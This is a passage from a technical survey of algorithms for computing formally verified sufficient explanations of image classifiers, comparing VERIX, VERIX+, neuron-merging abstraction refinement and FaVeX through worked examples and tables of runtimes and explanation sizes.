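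Their experiments were harder than those with VERIX because free pixels could take any value and the 100 images from each dataset were the ones on which the network was least confident. The networks had 40 ReLUs. After one hour on MNIST, the method had settled 40.4% more features than plain deletion with the same verifier and order, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller, but only 16% of the MNIST runs had finished. On average, the explanations were at most 1.61 times the minimum size for MNIST and about 1.2 times for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The true ratios may be lower, because the bound ignores contrastive sets of three or more features, such as {1, 3, 4} in the example, and because an MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, too many to test within an hour.

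Bassan and Katz got much faster results by grouping neighbouring pixels into bundles and fixing or freeing each bundle as a whole. The pixels in a free bundle can still vary independently, so the pixels in the fixed bundles form an ordinary sufficient explanation. Every MNIST run with bundles finished, taking 115 seconds on average.

Bundling makes explanations larger, because a whole bundle must stay fixed if even one of its pixels is needed. On MNIST, the guaranteed ratio of explanation size to the minimum number of pixels rose from 1.61 to 5.13. This probably overstates the increase in size, since the lower bound on that minimum counts only one pixel for each bundle that an explanation must contain. Based on sample images, Bassan and Katz judged the bundles easier to understand, but they did not test this with users.

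### Testing features in batches

Bundles change the explanation, but an algorithm can also test pixels together and still decide about each one separately. If a whole batch can vary without changing the prediction, any part of it can too, so one successful verifier call frees every feature in the batch. A failed call shows only that the features cannot all be freed together.

One way to use this is dichotomic search, which repeatedly halves the list of features to find the next one that must stay fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva mention it as an option but test one feature at a time in their experiments. Bassan and Katz use a version of it. Finding one such pixel among the 784 in an MNIST image takes about ten calls. If each search restarts from the full list, the method needs more calls than plain deletion once about 80 pixels must stay fixed, and most MNIST explanations are larger than that.

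VERIX+, the system introduced in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), avoids these restarts. It splits the list in half and tests the first half. If that half passes, VERIX+ frees it and tests the second half as a whole, splitting it only if it fails. If the first half fails, VERIX+ splits it and then splits the second half. It doesn't split a half that has only one feature.

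Suppose that only the last of eight features must stay fixed. The calls are:

1. Features 1 to 4 pass and become free.
2. Features 5 to 8 fail.
3. Features 5 and 6 pass and become free.
4. Features 7 and 8 fail.
5. Feature 7 passes and becomes free.
6. Feature 8 fails and stays fixed.

This takes six calls, compared with eight for plain deletion. Calls 2, 4 and 6 are identical because all eight features can move in each, so a program that stored its results would need only four calls.

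The saving depends on where the fixed features are in the order. If feature 1 has to stay fixed instead, the batches {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2} both fail. The search then tests features 1, 2, 3 and 4 separately before freeing the rest in two batches, so it makes eight calls and saves nothing.

The table gives the number of calls in several cases, assuming that each fixed feature can change the prediction alone and that the other features cannot change it even together. The last column covers QuickXplain, another batch method.

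| Features that must stay fixed | One at a time | Binary search | QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 and 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| all eight | 8 | 11 | 14 |

When most features must stay fixed, nearly every batch contains one of them and fails. The search then tests the features separately anyway, so the failed batches are extra work. For an MNIST digit in which every pixel had to stay fixed, binary search would make 1,295 calls instead of 784. The rows for two fixed features show that a good order also helps when testing in batches, because long batches can pass if the features that must stay fixed are together at the end.

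With a complete verifier, binary search returns the same explanation as testing one feature at a time in the same order. QuickXplain may return a different one because it can free later features before earlier ones. If the first half of a list fails, QuickXplain tests the second half before splitting the first, and frees the second half if it passes. Ulrich Junker developed QuickXplain in 2004 for sets of constraints that cannot all hold at once, and Huang and Marques-Silva adapted it to explanations. The VERIX+ version makes fewer verifier calls than theirs.

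In the four-feature example at ε = 0.1, with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, deletion and binary search both return {2, 4}. QuickXplain first tries freeing features 1 and 2 together, which fails because the margin can fall by 1.1. It then tries features 3 and 4, and frees both because the margin can fall by only 0.45. Adding feature 1 to these fails, with a fall of up to 1.05, but adding feature 2 succeeds, with a fall of at most 0.95. The fifth and last call confirms that feature 1 cannot be freed with the other three, so QuickXplain returns {1}, the minimum explanation.

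Changing the order of features this way does not always help. QuickXplain also has a worse worst case, with up to 2(d − 1) calls for d features, or 1,566 for an MNIST digit.

### What each part of VERIX+ contributes

VERIX+ also ranks pixels differently. The sensitivity measure in VERIX tries one replacement value per pixel, which may be far outside the radius and can miss the pixel's influence. For example, reversing a mid-grey pixel with value 0.5 leaves it unchanged, so its measured sensitivity is zero however much it matters. VERIX+ instead lets each pixel range over its full interval of ±ε, with all others fixed, and uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. Pixels with the highest lower bounds come first. These calculations are independent, so they can run in parallel.

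VERIX+ also speeds up the individual calls. To prove that the prediction stays the same, VERIX compares the predicted class with each of the nine other classes in a separate query. A successful proof needs all nine queries, but a failed call can end at the first counterexample. VERIX+ starts with the class that has the second-highest score, since the prediction is most likely to change to that class. This confidence ranking saves time mainly when a feature has to stay fixed.

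Wu and colleagues tested these changes on six networks with 20 ReLUs each, using ε = 5% for MNIST and 1% for traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks are fully connected (FC) or convolutional (CNN). From left to right, the columns add one change at a time, except the last, which replaces binary search with QuickXplain. Confidence ranking and binary search leave the explanations unchanged, so their columns give only times.

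| Network | VERIX | + confidence ranking | + binary search | + bound-based order | QuickXplain instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 186.7 pixels, 92.3 s | 81.4 s | 29.6 s | 179.5 pixels, 28.4 s | 179.0 pixels, 32.2 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 105.7 pixels, 439.2 s | 398.9 s | 46.3 s | 100.8 pixels, 42.0 s | 100.6 pixels, 47.4 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 529.4 pixels, 614.9 s | 488.0 s | 233.8 s | 333.6 pixels, 149.7 s | 333.4 pixels, 196.1 s |
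| GTSRB-CNN | 569.0 pixels, 1,897.6 s | 1,312.7 s | 394.0 s | 355.8 pixels, 251.0 s | 355.3 pixels, 330.1 s |
| CIFAR10-FC | 588.9 pixels, 438.0 s | 357.7 s | 292.2 s | 465.8 pixels, 238.8 s | 465.7 pixels, 316.9 s |
| CIFAR10-CNN | 664.8 pixels, 1,617.0 s | 1,033.5 s | 448.2 s | 553.5 pixels, 371.1 s | 552.8 pixels, 482.2 s |

Binary search and confidence ranking work best in opposite conditions. On MNIST-CNN, where only 13% of the pixels stay fixed, binary search cuts the time by 88% and confidence ranking by 9%. On CIFAR10-FC, where 58% stay fixed, each saves about 18%. The time saved also depends on where the fixed pixels fall in the order and how hard each call is. On CIFAR10-CNN, 65% of the pixels stay fixed, yet binary search still cuts the time by more than half.

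The bound-based order accounts for most of the reduction in size. It shortens traffic-sign explanations by about 37%, but MNIST explanations by only 4 to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the MNIST explanations were already close to the minimum. They may be right, but they did not compute lower bounds like those of Bassan and Katz, which could have tested this.

On the convolutional networks for signs and photographs, the new order also slowed one-at-a-time testing by about 10% but sped up binary search. The new order probably groups the free pixels into longer runs, which helps binary search, but it also frees more pixels, which makes individual calls harder.

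QuickXplain is useful mainly when the order is poor. With the old order on GTSRB-CNN, it reduced the average explanation from 569 to 506 pixels and took 18% longer than binary search. With the bound-based order, it removed only half a pixel on average and took 32% longer. For images like these, binary search with the bound-based order is the better choice.

Neither change makes the verification problem easier, and the networks tested were no larger than those in the main VERIX experiments. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, the later conference version of the work, that VERIX+ also scales to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. De Palma and colleagues have since rerun these search strategies with another verifier.

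### Running calls in parallel

Testing features in batches reduces the number of calls, but the remaining calls still run one after another because each test depends on which features are already free. In *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) identify this as the main bottleneck for inputs with thousands of features and look for ways to run calls in parallel.

Suppose several processors each test adding a different feature to the current set of free features. Every feature that fails must stay fixed whatever happens later, so the algorithm can use all the failures at once. It may not be able to free all the features that pass. In the four-feature example at ε = 0.1, each feature passes when it moves alone, but features 1 and 2 cannot both be free. The algorithm can therefore free one feature and retest the others that passed, or check a group of them together.

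Parallel search therefore helps most when many features fail, which is when binary search helps least. Parallel search also needs more hardware. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024), which searches for contrastive sets, used 60 processor cores for its parallel algorithm, one for each verifier and one to coordinate them, but only two for its dichotomic search. Comparing only the running times would leave out this difference in hardware.

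According to Wu and colleagues, Izza and colleagues' dichotomic search always made more calls than there were features, because it started again from the beginning after fixing each feature. Wu and colleagues propose combining VERIX+ with parallel calls as future work.

### What the order decides

Explanations are sound whatever order the features are tested in, and with a complete verifier that never runs out of time, every order produces a minimal explanation. The order determines which minimal explanation the algorithm finds and how long this takes. With a time limit, the order can also affect whether the algorithm proves minimality, since some orders lead to harder verifier calls.

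A smaller radius ε can produce a larger explanation. For one aircraft input, Huang and Marques-Silva's deletion algorithm kept two features fixed at ε = 0.1 but four at ε = 0.05, with no timeouts. The two-feature explanation is still sufficient at the smaller radius, because every change allowed there is also allowed at the larger one. The algorithm missed it because the smaller radius let it free other features early on.

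The four-feature example behaves the same way with the order 1, 3, 4, 2. At ε = 0.17, feature 1 could lower the margin by 1.02, so it stays fixed, which leaves enough margin to free features 3 and 4. At ε = 0.16, feature 1 could lower the margin by only 0.96, so it becomes free and uses nearly all the margin, and the other three features have to stay fixed.

Deletion can reach any minimal explanation by testing that explanation's features last. All the other features become free because the explanation is sufficient, and then none of its own features can be freed because it is minimal. The ideal order for finding a small explanation therefore tests the features of a minimum explanation last. But finding that order requires already knowing the explanation, so the method looks circular.

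Bassan and Katz rank pixels with LIME, even though the lack of guarantees in methods like LIME motivated verified explanations. Single-feature rankings can also miss combinations. Suppose feature A can change the prediction only together with B, C or D, and no combination without A can change it. None of the four changes the prediction when tested alone. If A is tested first, it becomes free and the other three must stay fixed, whereas if it is tested last, the explanation contains only A.

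The objection does not affect the proof, but it is stronger when people treat the explanation as a map of which pixels are important to the network's output. Pixels near the end of the order are more likely to stay fixed, so the explanation tends to resemble the ranking.

For a 30 mph sign, Wu and colleagues write that the VERIX+ explanation "makes more sense" than the one from VERIX because it focuses on the number, while the VERIX explanation is scattered over the background. It is also much smaller, with 117 pixels instead of 276. But if every call finished, both explanations are minimal for the same prediction. The VERIX+ explanation looks more sensible because of the ranking, so its appearance is not independent evidence that the network relies on the number. In the VERIX paper, Wu and colleagues propose size as a rough proxy for how trustworthy an explanation is because smaller explanations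 looked more sensible, but this reasoning has the same weakness.

A feature is certain to appear in the explanation, whatever the order, only if it can change the prediction on its own. Wu and colleagues suggest that VERIX could expose a biased skin-disease model by including skin tone in the explanation. But if skin tone affects the diagnosis only in combination with other features, an algorithm that tests it early may free it and leave it out. Someone looking for this kind of bias should test skin tone last, when the most other features are free to vary with it.

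## Explaining a smaller network that encloses the original (2025)

A good order and batch tests reduce the number of verifier calls, but each call still covers the whole network. Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each call needs by proving most of an explanation on a much smaller network. They build this network so that its proofs also hold for the original, and enlarge it only when a proof fails. Software verification has long used this approach, called abstraction refinement.

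### Merging neurons

The smaller network is built using a method from *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023). Over a small region around one image, the outputs of many neurons barely change. A sigmoid neuron's output often stays close to its lower limit of 0 or its upper limit of 1 throughout the region, and a ReLU whose input stays negative always outputs 0.

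Ladner and Althoff compute a range for each neuron's output over the region and group neurons whose ranges lie close to the same value. They then delete the grouped neurons and add everything these could have contributed to the bias of the next layer:

new bias = b + W·I

Here b is the old bias, I contains the ranges of the deleted neurons, and W contains the weights that connect those neurons to the next layer. The new bias is an interval, so the small network outputs a set of possible scores for each class instead of a single number.

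For any input in the region, the true values of the deleted neurons lie within I, so the true scores lie within the sets that the small network outputs. Bassan and colleagues call a set of features sufficient for the small network if the predicted class's lowest possible score is never below another class's highest possible score. Any such set is therefore also sufficient for the original network. They call it an abstract explanation, a term that Boumazouza and colleagues also use for sets proved with linear bounds.

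A failed proof on the small network shows nothing about the original, because the possible scores of two classes may overlap only at values that the original network never produces.

The ranges are valid for one region only. Freeing another pixel enlarges the region, so the algorithm builds a new small network for each query. According to Bassan and colleagues, building it takes little time compared with the verification.

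### What merging loses

The toy network used earlier to illustrate interval bounds, with the input (0, 1, 1), also shows the drawback of merging. When features 2 and 3 are fixed and feature 1 ranges from 0 to 1, the outputs of its three hidden ReLUs lie in [3, 5], [3, 5] and [6, 7]. These ranges give scores of [15, 22] for class 1 and [46, 55] for class 2, which earlier proved {2, 3} sufficient.

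The merged version replaces all three hidden neurons with one that covers their combined range, [3, 7]. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones, 4 for class 1 and 7 for class 2. Class 2 also has a bias of 10. The class 1 score now lies in [12, 28] and the class 2 score in [31, 59]. The guaranteed margin falls from 24 to 3, which is still enough to prove that class 2 scores higher.

Fixing only feature 3 is sufficient for the original network, where plain intervals give scores of [8, 22] and [37, 55], but intervals on the merged network don't prove this. The single merged neuron ranges over [1, 7], so the scores lie in [4, 28] and [17, 59], which overlap. The third neuron contributes most to class 2 and never falls below 5 in the original network, but merging it with the others allows its value to fall to 1. Merging only the first two neurons restores [8, 22] and [37, 55] because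 their weights are identical.

Adding up weights in this way is a simplification and is not sound in general. The real construction gives each deleted neuron its own range, so on this network it would lose nothing compared with plain intervals. It does lose the connections between neurons, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. Four inputs all equal 1, each free input can move by 0.1, and the network predicts class 1 if its output is positive. Two of the five hidden ReLUs output 0 throughout the region. The other three, and the output, are:

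h₃ = 0.1x₁
h₄ = 0.2x₂
h₅ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.3x₄
output = h₅ − 5h₃ − 5h₄ = 0.5x₁ + x₃ − 1.3x₄

The output at the original input is 0.2. Feature 2 has no effect on it, because its contributions through h₄ and h₅ cancel.

The reduction rate, ρ, is the share of neurons that the small network keeps. At ρ = 20% this network keeps only h₅, and at 40% it keeps h₄ and h₅.

| ρ | Free features | Possible outputs | Result |
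|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.05 to 0.35 | proved |
| 20% | 1, 2 | −0.15 to 0.55 | undecided |
| 40% | 1, 2 | 0.05 to 0.35 | proved |
| 40% | 1, 2, 3 | −0.05 to 0.45 | undecided |
| 100% | 1, 2, 3 | 0.05 to 0.35 | proved |
| 100% | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −0.08 to 0.48 | counterexample |

At 20%, replacing h₄ with an interval removes the cancellation, so the verifier cannot free feature 2. As the network grows, the explanation shrinks from {2, 3, 4} to {3, 4} and then to {4}. The last failure is genuine because the input (0.9, 1, 0.9, 1.1) gives an output of −0.08.

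### Enlarging the network

The full algorithm is deletion with an inner loop. It starts at ρ = 10% and takes the pixels in order of sensitivity, least sensitive first, as VERIX does. For each pixel:

1. It builds a small network for the region in which this pixel and all those freed earlier can move.
2. If the verifier proves the prediction constant, the pixel becomes free.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm extracts a candidate counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the original also changes its prediction, the pixel stays fixed.
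4. If the original does not, the small network was too coarse. The algorithm raises ρ by 10 percentage points and tries again, up to the full network.

The next pixel starts at the rate the last one needed, because queries get harder as more pixels become free. Each larger network may merge only neurons that the previous one merged. Without this rule, two networks could lose different information, and a set proved sufficient on the smaller one might fail on the larger.

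The refinement loop adds queries. With n features and ξ refinements, the total time is at most proportional to (n + ξ) times that of the slowest query, so the method saves time only if the smaller networks are much faster to verify than the original.

A user can stop the algorithm at any point and still have a sufficient explanation for the original network, because the algorithm has proved that each removal was safe. The same is true of plain deletion, but it usually takes longer to reach an explanation of a given size. If the user stops early, some pixels stay fixed that the algorithm has not yet tested. Even if it has tested them all at some ρ below 100%, the explanation may be minimal only for the small network, as {3, 4} is at 40% in the example.

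### When the final explanation is minimal

Bassan and colleagues prove that the algorithm ends with a minimal explanation, the same one that deletion finds on the original network. Their proof assumes that any pixel that could be free will eventually pass its test, if necessary on the full network, and this assumption requires a complete verifier.

Their experiments use CORA, a verifier that propagates sets of values through the network layer by layer. In Ladner and Althoff's work with CORA, these sets are zonotopes, which represent how neurons vary together but can include values that a nonlinear layer cannot output. Such a verifier can fail to prove a true statement even at ρ = 100%, so the final explanation may be sufficient without being proved minimal, as with plain deletion.

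The toy network has the same problem. Its minimal explanation is empty, although Bassan and colleagues describe {3} as minimal. The true margin is 10 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 19x₃, which never falls below 10, so no feature needs to be fixed. {3} appears minimal under plain intervals because freeing all three features gives overlapping scores of [0, 22] and [10, 55].

### Sizes and times

The experiments used three image classifiers. The MNIST network has seven layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network has two convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers with ReLUs. Both come from the verification competition. Bassan and colleagues trained the third, a traffic-sign network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, which reached 84.8% accuracy on 43 classes. For colour images, each pixel counts as one feature.

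The baseline is deletion on the original network with the same verifier. The upper rows show the average time to finish, and the lower rows show the average number of fixed pixels under a time limit, including for small networks with a constant ρ.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Radius ε | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Time, original network | 207.8 s | 1,838.2 s | 23,504 s |
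| Time, with refinement | 122.0 s | 1,180.5 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit for sizes below | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Size, original network | 408.7 | 448.7 | 502.4 |
| Size, with refinement | 204.4 | 308.2 | 230.6 |
| Size, ρ = 10% only | 507.3 | 850.6 | – |
| Size, ρ = 20% only | 420.6 | 806.4 | 704.6 |
| Size, ρ = 30% only | 340.0 | 687.1 | 605.0 |
| Size, ρ = 50% only | 285.5 | 346.3 | 392.6 |
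| Size, ρ = 70% only | 325.6 | 311.5 | 292.6 |
| Size, ρ = 90% only | 372.7 | 310.6 | 333.7 |

(The published GTSRB size for ρ = 10% repeats the baseline's, probably by mistake.)

Refinement cuts runtime by 41%, 36% and 56%. Its explanations are smaller only because it is faster. The time limits are about half of what the baseline needs, and every pixel the baseline has not reached when time runs out still counts as fixed. Given enough time and a complete verifier, both methods return the same set.

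The savings depend on how much faster the small networks are. On traffic signs, an average query took 1.9 seconds at ρ = 10% and 15.7 seconds at 90%. On MNIST, the times were 0.08 and 0.25 seconds. On CIFAR-10, they rose from 0.35 seconds to 0.90 at ρ = 50% and then levelled off, while the baseline's total comes to about 1.8 seconds per pixel. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 seems to come from removing the first tenth of the neurons, which would explain why a constant ρ of 70% or 90% does almost as well as refinement there.

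Bassan and colleagues plot the share of pixels settled at each ρ and conclude that the coarser networks settle the majority. The table allows a rough check of this conclusion. A network with 10% of the neurons frees 35% of the pixels on MNIST but only 17% on CIFAR-10. A network with 50% of the neurons frees 66% on CIFAR-10, close to the 70% that refinement frees. The conclusion therefore holds only if "coarser" includes networks half the size of the original.

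Sigmoid networks benefit more than ReLU networks, probably because so many sigmoid neurons stay near 0 or 1. Under a time limit, explanations for ReLU networks were 14% smaller than the baseline's on MNIST and 17% smaller on traffic signs, compared with 50% and 54% for the sigmoid networks in the table. Time savings did not grow with network size across three CIFAR-10 networks (29%, 25% and 29%, from smallest to largest), although Bassan and colleagues expect larger gains on larger networks. On a small text classifier with few nonlinear neurons, the time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds.

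The 2025 paper reports 36 seconds per explanation for the network that steers a taxiing aircraft, while Wu and colleagues needed almost two and a half hours. The two studies used different verifiers, so this comparison does not measure the effect of merging.

The radii are small. Bassan and colleagues chose 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because the network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, adjacent values in an 8-bit image differ by about 0.004, so the proof covers no other 8-bit image. The results are also sensitive to the radius. On MNIST, raising it from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 to 219 pixels and the time from 53 to 110 seconds.

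### Comparison with heuristic explanations

The low sufficiency rates for Anchors in the first section come from the same experiments at these radii. Bassan and colleagues also tested SIS (Sufficient Input Subsets), another heuristic search for a small set of features that preserves the prediction. The table gives the share of 100 images with a sufficient explanation and the average time.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
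|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.56 s | 3%, 1.17 s | 17%, 0.14 s |
| SIS | 22%, 322.7 s | 0%, 553.9 s | 6%, 95.1 s |
| Refinement | 100%, 122.0 s | 100%, 1,180.5 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

SIS is a poor choice on MNIST, where it takes longer than the verified method and usually returns an insufficient set. Anchors is harder to judge because it is hundreds of times faster and does not aim to rule out every counterexample. The sufficiency rates may be somewhat too low if the check counted sets as insufficient when CORA could neither prove nor disprove that they were sufficient. Still, the changes allowed here are tiny, so an Anchors explanation is not a guarantee even for nearly identical images.

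On traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in the verified explanations lay within the annotated area of the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. This is weak evidence that the verified explanations are better, because the photographs are cropped so that even randomly chosen pixels would often fall on the sign, and because the sensitivity ranking also influences which pixels stay fixed.

### Whether the intermediate explanations help a reader

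Bassan and colleagues argue that watching the explanation shrink gives users more insight than the final set alone. They colour each pixel by the ρ at which it became free. On one sign, the red circle became free at ρ = 10%, and they conclude that it "does not seem to be very important".

The colours do not support this conclusion. The algorithm tests the least sensitive pixels first, while ρ is lowest, so the colours partly repeat the sensitivity ranking. They also depend on what each merge loses. In the appendix example, feature 1 affects the output and becomes free at 20%. Feature 2 has no effect on the output, but it cannot become free at 20% even if the algorithm tests it first, because the possible outputs then range from 0 to 0.4 and class 1 needs a positive output. The coloured map would therefore make feature 2 look more important than feature 1.

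The paper supports its claim with sample images, not with a test of whether people understand the network better. The intermediate sets are useful to someone who needs a sound explanation within a time limit, because each is sufficient and smaller than the last. The order in which pixels leave the explanation should not be read as a ranking of their importance.

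## Reusing verifier work and reporting timeouts (December 2025)

Merging neurons reduces the computation in each verifier call, but each call still reuses nothing from the previous one, even though the two often differ by a single pixel. FaVeX, released by De Palma and colleagues in December 2025, keeps the full network and reuses work from earlier calls. It can also treat a feature differently when the verifier runs out of time. This matters for large networks, such as the one whose MNIST explanations took four hours and contained no pixel with a counterexample.

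De Palma and colleagues compared FaVeX with the search strategies of VERIX and VERIX+. They reran both on OVAL, a branch-and-bound verifier from the University of Oxford that runs on graphics processors, and gave every strategy the same order of features. The differences in runtime therefore come from the strategies.

### Binary search until the first failure

FaVeX first tests all features together and halves any batch that fails, much as VERIX+ does. Each batch gets a tenth of the time limit for a single feature. If a batch times out, FaVeX splits it, so the short limit may lead to extra verifier calls but cannot by itself add a feature to the explanation.

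Once a single feature fails its test, FaVeX stops using batches and tests all the remaining features one at a time. Since the least influential features come first, the free ones have probably used up most of the margin by then, and another long run of free features is unlikely. If every pixel of an MNIST digit had to stay fixed, FaVeX would make about 794 calls, compared with 1,295 for VERIX+. It would need only about ten failed batches to get down to a single pixel, and then one call for each pixel.

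The rule wastes verifier calls when an early feature cannot be freed but most later ones could be. When only the first of eight features must stay fixed, FaVeX makes 11 calls, three more than plain deletion, because it never tests the other seven together.

### Reusing earlier splits

When a branch-and-bound query ends, FaVeX stores its final cases, called the leaves of the search tree, and starts the next query from them.

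One of the paper's examples is a small network with nine input features. A query in which features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary ends with three leaves:

- neuron 13 has a non-negative input
- neuron 13 has a negative input and neuron 11 a non-negative one
- both have negative inputs

The next query also lets feature 9 vary. It starts from these three cases, so the verifier doesn't have to compute bounds for the undivided problem or for the intermediate case in which only the sign of neuron 13 is known. This is safe because the three cases cover every possible input. FaVeX reuses only the splits. The old bounds no longer hold because the region has grown, so the verifier has to compute new ones for each case.

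The idea of reusing verifier work comes from research on verifying networks after they are updated. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) reused the splits from one proof after a small change to the weights, dropping the splits that had helped little. This made verification 2.4 times as fast on average for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Old splits can also slow a query down, since the verifier has to process every stored case even if the new query needs fewer. FaVeX therefore discards the stored cases when there are too many. It also discards them after a single feature times out, because starting from the same cases would probably cause another timeout.

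Proofs can carry over in the opposite direction, from a larger region to a smaller one. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record each combination of ReLU signs for which the verifier has ruled out a counterexample. No smaller region inside the original can contain a counterexample with those signs either, so the verifier can skip that combination when it checks one.

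This helps explanations very little, because during a binary search the region shrinks only after a batch fails, and each success makes it larger. Only 70 of 1,000 traffic signs produced any combinations to reuse, and on those 70 the average explanation found within the time budget fell from 849 to 844 pixels. The same technique nearly halved the average time of a task in which the verifier repeatedly splits the input range, so that every new query covers part of an old one.

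### Attacking through the new feature only

FaVeX first runs the verifier's ordinary short attack, which varies all the free features. If that finds no counterexample, FaVeX varies only the new feature and holds the earlier ones at the values from the previous search that came closest to a misclassification. It runs 128 of these single-feature searches in parallel, including one from each end of the new feature's range.

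The four-feature example from the first section, with margin 1.0 − 6δ₁ + 5δ₂ − 3δ₃ + 1.5δ₄ and ε = 0.1, shows how this works with the features taken in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. After feature 1 becomes free, the worst point has δ₁ = 0.1 and a margin of 0.4.

1. For feature 2, the attack keeps δ₁ = 0.1 and tries δ₂ = −0.1. The margin falls to −0.1, so feature 2 stays fixed and returns to its actual value.
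2. For feature 3, δ₃ = 0.1 lowers the margin only to 0.1. The attack fails, and the verifier proves that feature 3 can be free.
3. For feature 4, the attack keeps δ₁ and δ₃ at 0.1 and tries δ₄ = −0.1. The margin falls to −0.05, so feature 4 stays fixed.

In a linear model, this search always finds a counterexample if one exists, because the worst value of each feature does not depend on the others. In a network with hidden layers, it can miss one, because changing the new feature may change which values of the earlier features are worst. The verifier then continues with its usual search, so verification takes longer but the result is still correct.

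### Ordering features by the margin

FaVeX ranks pixels much as VERIX+ does, but by how far each can lower the margin instead of the predicted class's score. VERIX+ treats a pixel as harmless if it raises a rival class's score without lowering the predicted class's score, but FaVeX moves such a pixel towards the end of the order.

De Palma and colleagues argue that the margin is the better measure because the verifier has to prove that it stays above zero. The argument is sound, but ordering pixels by margin does not reliably give smaller explanations. They tried two ways of bounding the margin, plain intervals and α-CROWN, which uses linear bounds with adjustable slopes. On a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the α-CROWN order reduced the average CIFAR-10 explanation from 223 pixels to 204. For MNIST digits on the same network, the VERIX+ order gave 77 pixels, while the margin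 order gave 83 with intervals and 102 with α-CROWN, so the tighter bounds produced the worse order. A precise bound on the effect of changing one pixel alone may be a poor predictor of its effect when hundreds of others change too.

### Times on small networks

The table gives the average time in seconds for a standard explanation, over 100 images per row. The networks are fully connected with two hidden layers of 10 or 50 ReLUs each. Each column of times from the third onwards adds one technique to binary search, and the last shows the complete FaVeX.

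| Network and dataset | One at a time | Binary search | + leaf reuse | + restricted attack | + stop after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10, MNIST | 183 | 65 | – | 26 | 21 |
| 2 × 10, GTSRB | 518 | 345 | – | 56 | 26 |
| 2 × 50, MNIST | 243 | 146 | – | 58 | 48 |
| 2 × 50, GTSRB | 688 | 477 | 275 | 55 | 30 |
| 2 × 50, CIFAR-10 | 468 | 198 | 111 | 25 | 14 |

(Dashes mark networks so small that a mixed-integer solver settles the query before any splitting, so there are no leaves to reuse.)

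FaVeX is faster in every row, and its explanations are no larger. On traffic signs with the larger network, it cuts the time from 688 seconds to 30, and the average explanation still has 287 pixels. The restricted attack gives the largest speedup, cutting the time in that row from 275 to 55 seconds. Without it, the verifier often has to search through many cases before it finds a counterexample. Abandoning batches after the first failure then saves almost half of the remaining time.

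### Letting undecided features vary

Standard deletion keeps a feature fixed when the verifier times out, just as it does when the verifier finds a counterexample, so readers can't tell from the explanation which features are necessary.

De Palma and colleagues define a verifier-optimal explanation, which reports the two cases separately. It sorts the features into three sets:

- R, the invariant features, which the verifier has proved can vary together
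- C, the features for which it has found a counterexample
- U, the unknown features, for which it has found neither

FaVeX tests feature i by varying it together with the features in R and U. After a proof, i joins R. After a timeout, it joins U, the set of unknown features, which keep varying in all later queries. After a counterexample, it joins C and returns to its actual value. The explanation consists of the features in C and U.

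This makes counterexamples much easier to find. There is usually a gap between the largest region that a verifier can prove and the smallest one that contains a counterexample. Standard deletion never crosses this gap because it adds one pixel to a region that the verifier can only just prove, gets no answer, and removes the pixel before trying the next. When the unknown pixels stay in, the region grows until one more pixel is enough to change the prediction. The restricted attack suits this procedure well because it adds each new pixel's effect to the worst point found so far.

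Formally, let v(A) be the verifier's answer when the features in A vary and all others are fixed. The definition has three conditions:

1. v(R) is a proof, and v(R ∪ {j}) is not a proof for any j in C or U.
2. v(R ∪ U) is unknown.
3. v(R ∪ U ∪ {i}) is a counterexample for every i in C.

Condition 1 makes R maximal, meaning the verifier cannot free any more features. Condition 2 only makes sense if U is non-empty, since otherwise it contradicts condition 1. With a complete verifier, U is empty and the definition reduces to that of a minimal explanation.

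If R ∪ U contains no counterexample and the verifier merely failed to prove this, then C alone is sufficient. It is also minimal, because condition 3 supplies a counterexample for each of its features. Without that assumption, the explanation that the verifier has proved is C ∪ U.

For example, take the cautious verifier from the first section, which overstates every effect by 20%. In the order 4, 3, 2, 1 at ε = 0.1, it frees features 4 and 3 but cannot decide about feature 2, so R = {3, 4} and U = {2}. Also freeing feature 1 produces a counterexample, so C = {1}. Standard deletion returns {1, 2} without distinguishing the undecided feature from the one with a counterexample. Here C happens to be the minimum explanation, but the verifier has not proved that it is sufficient.

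### Whether the invariant set is maximal

The nine-feature network classifies samples from a breast-cancer dataset. De Palma and colleagues test its features in numerical order at ε = 0.6, once for a standard explanation and once for a verifier-optimal one.

| Feature | Standard run | Verifier-optimal run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proof, free | proof, invariant |
| 6 | counterexample, fixed | counterexample, fixed |
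| 7 | timeout, fixed | timeout, keeps varying |
| 8 | proof, free | counterexample, fixed |
| 9 | timeout, fixed | counterexample, fixed |
| Explanation | {6, 7, 9} | {6, 7, 8, 9} |

Feature 8 gets different results because the two queries cover different regions. In the standard run, it varies together with features 1 to 5, and in the other run, feature 7 varies too.

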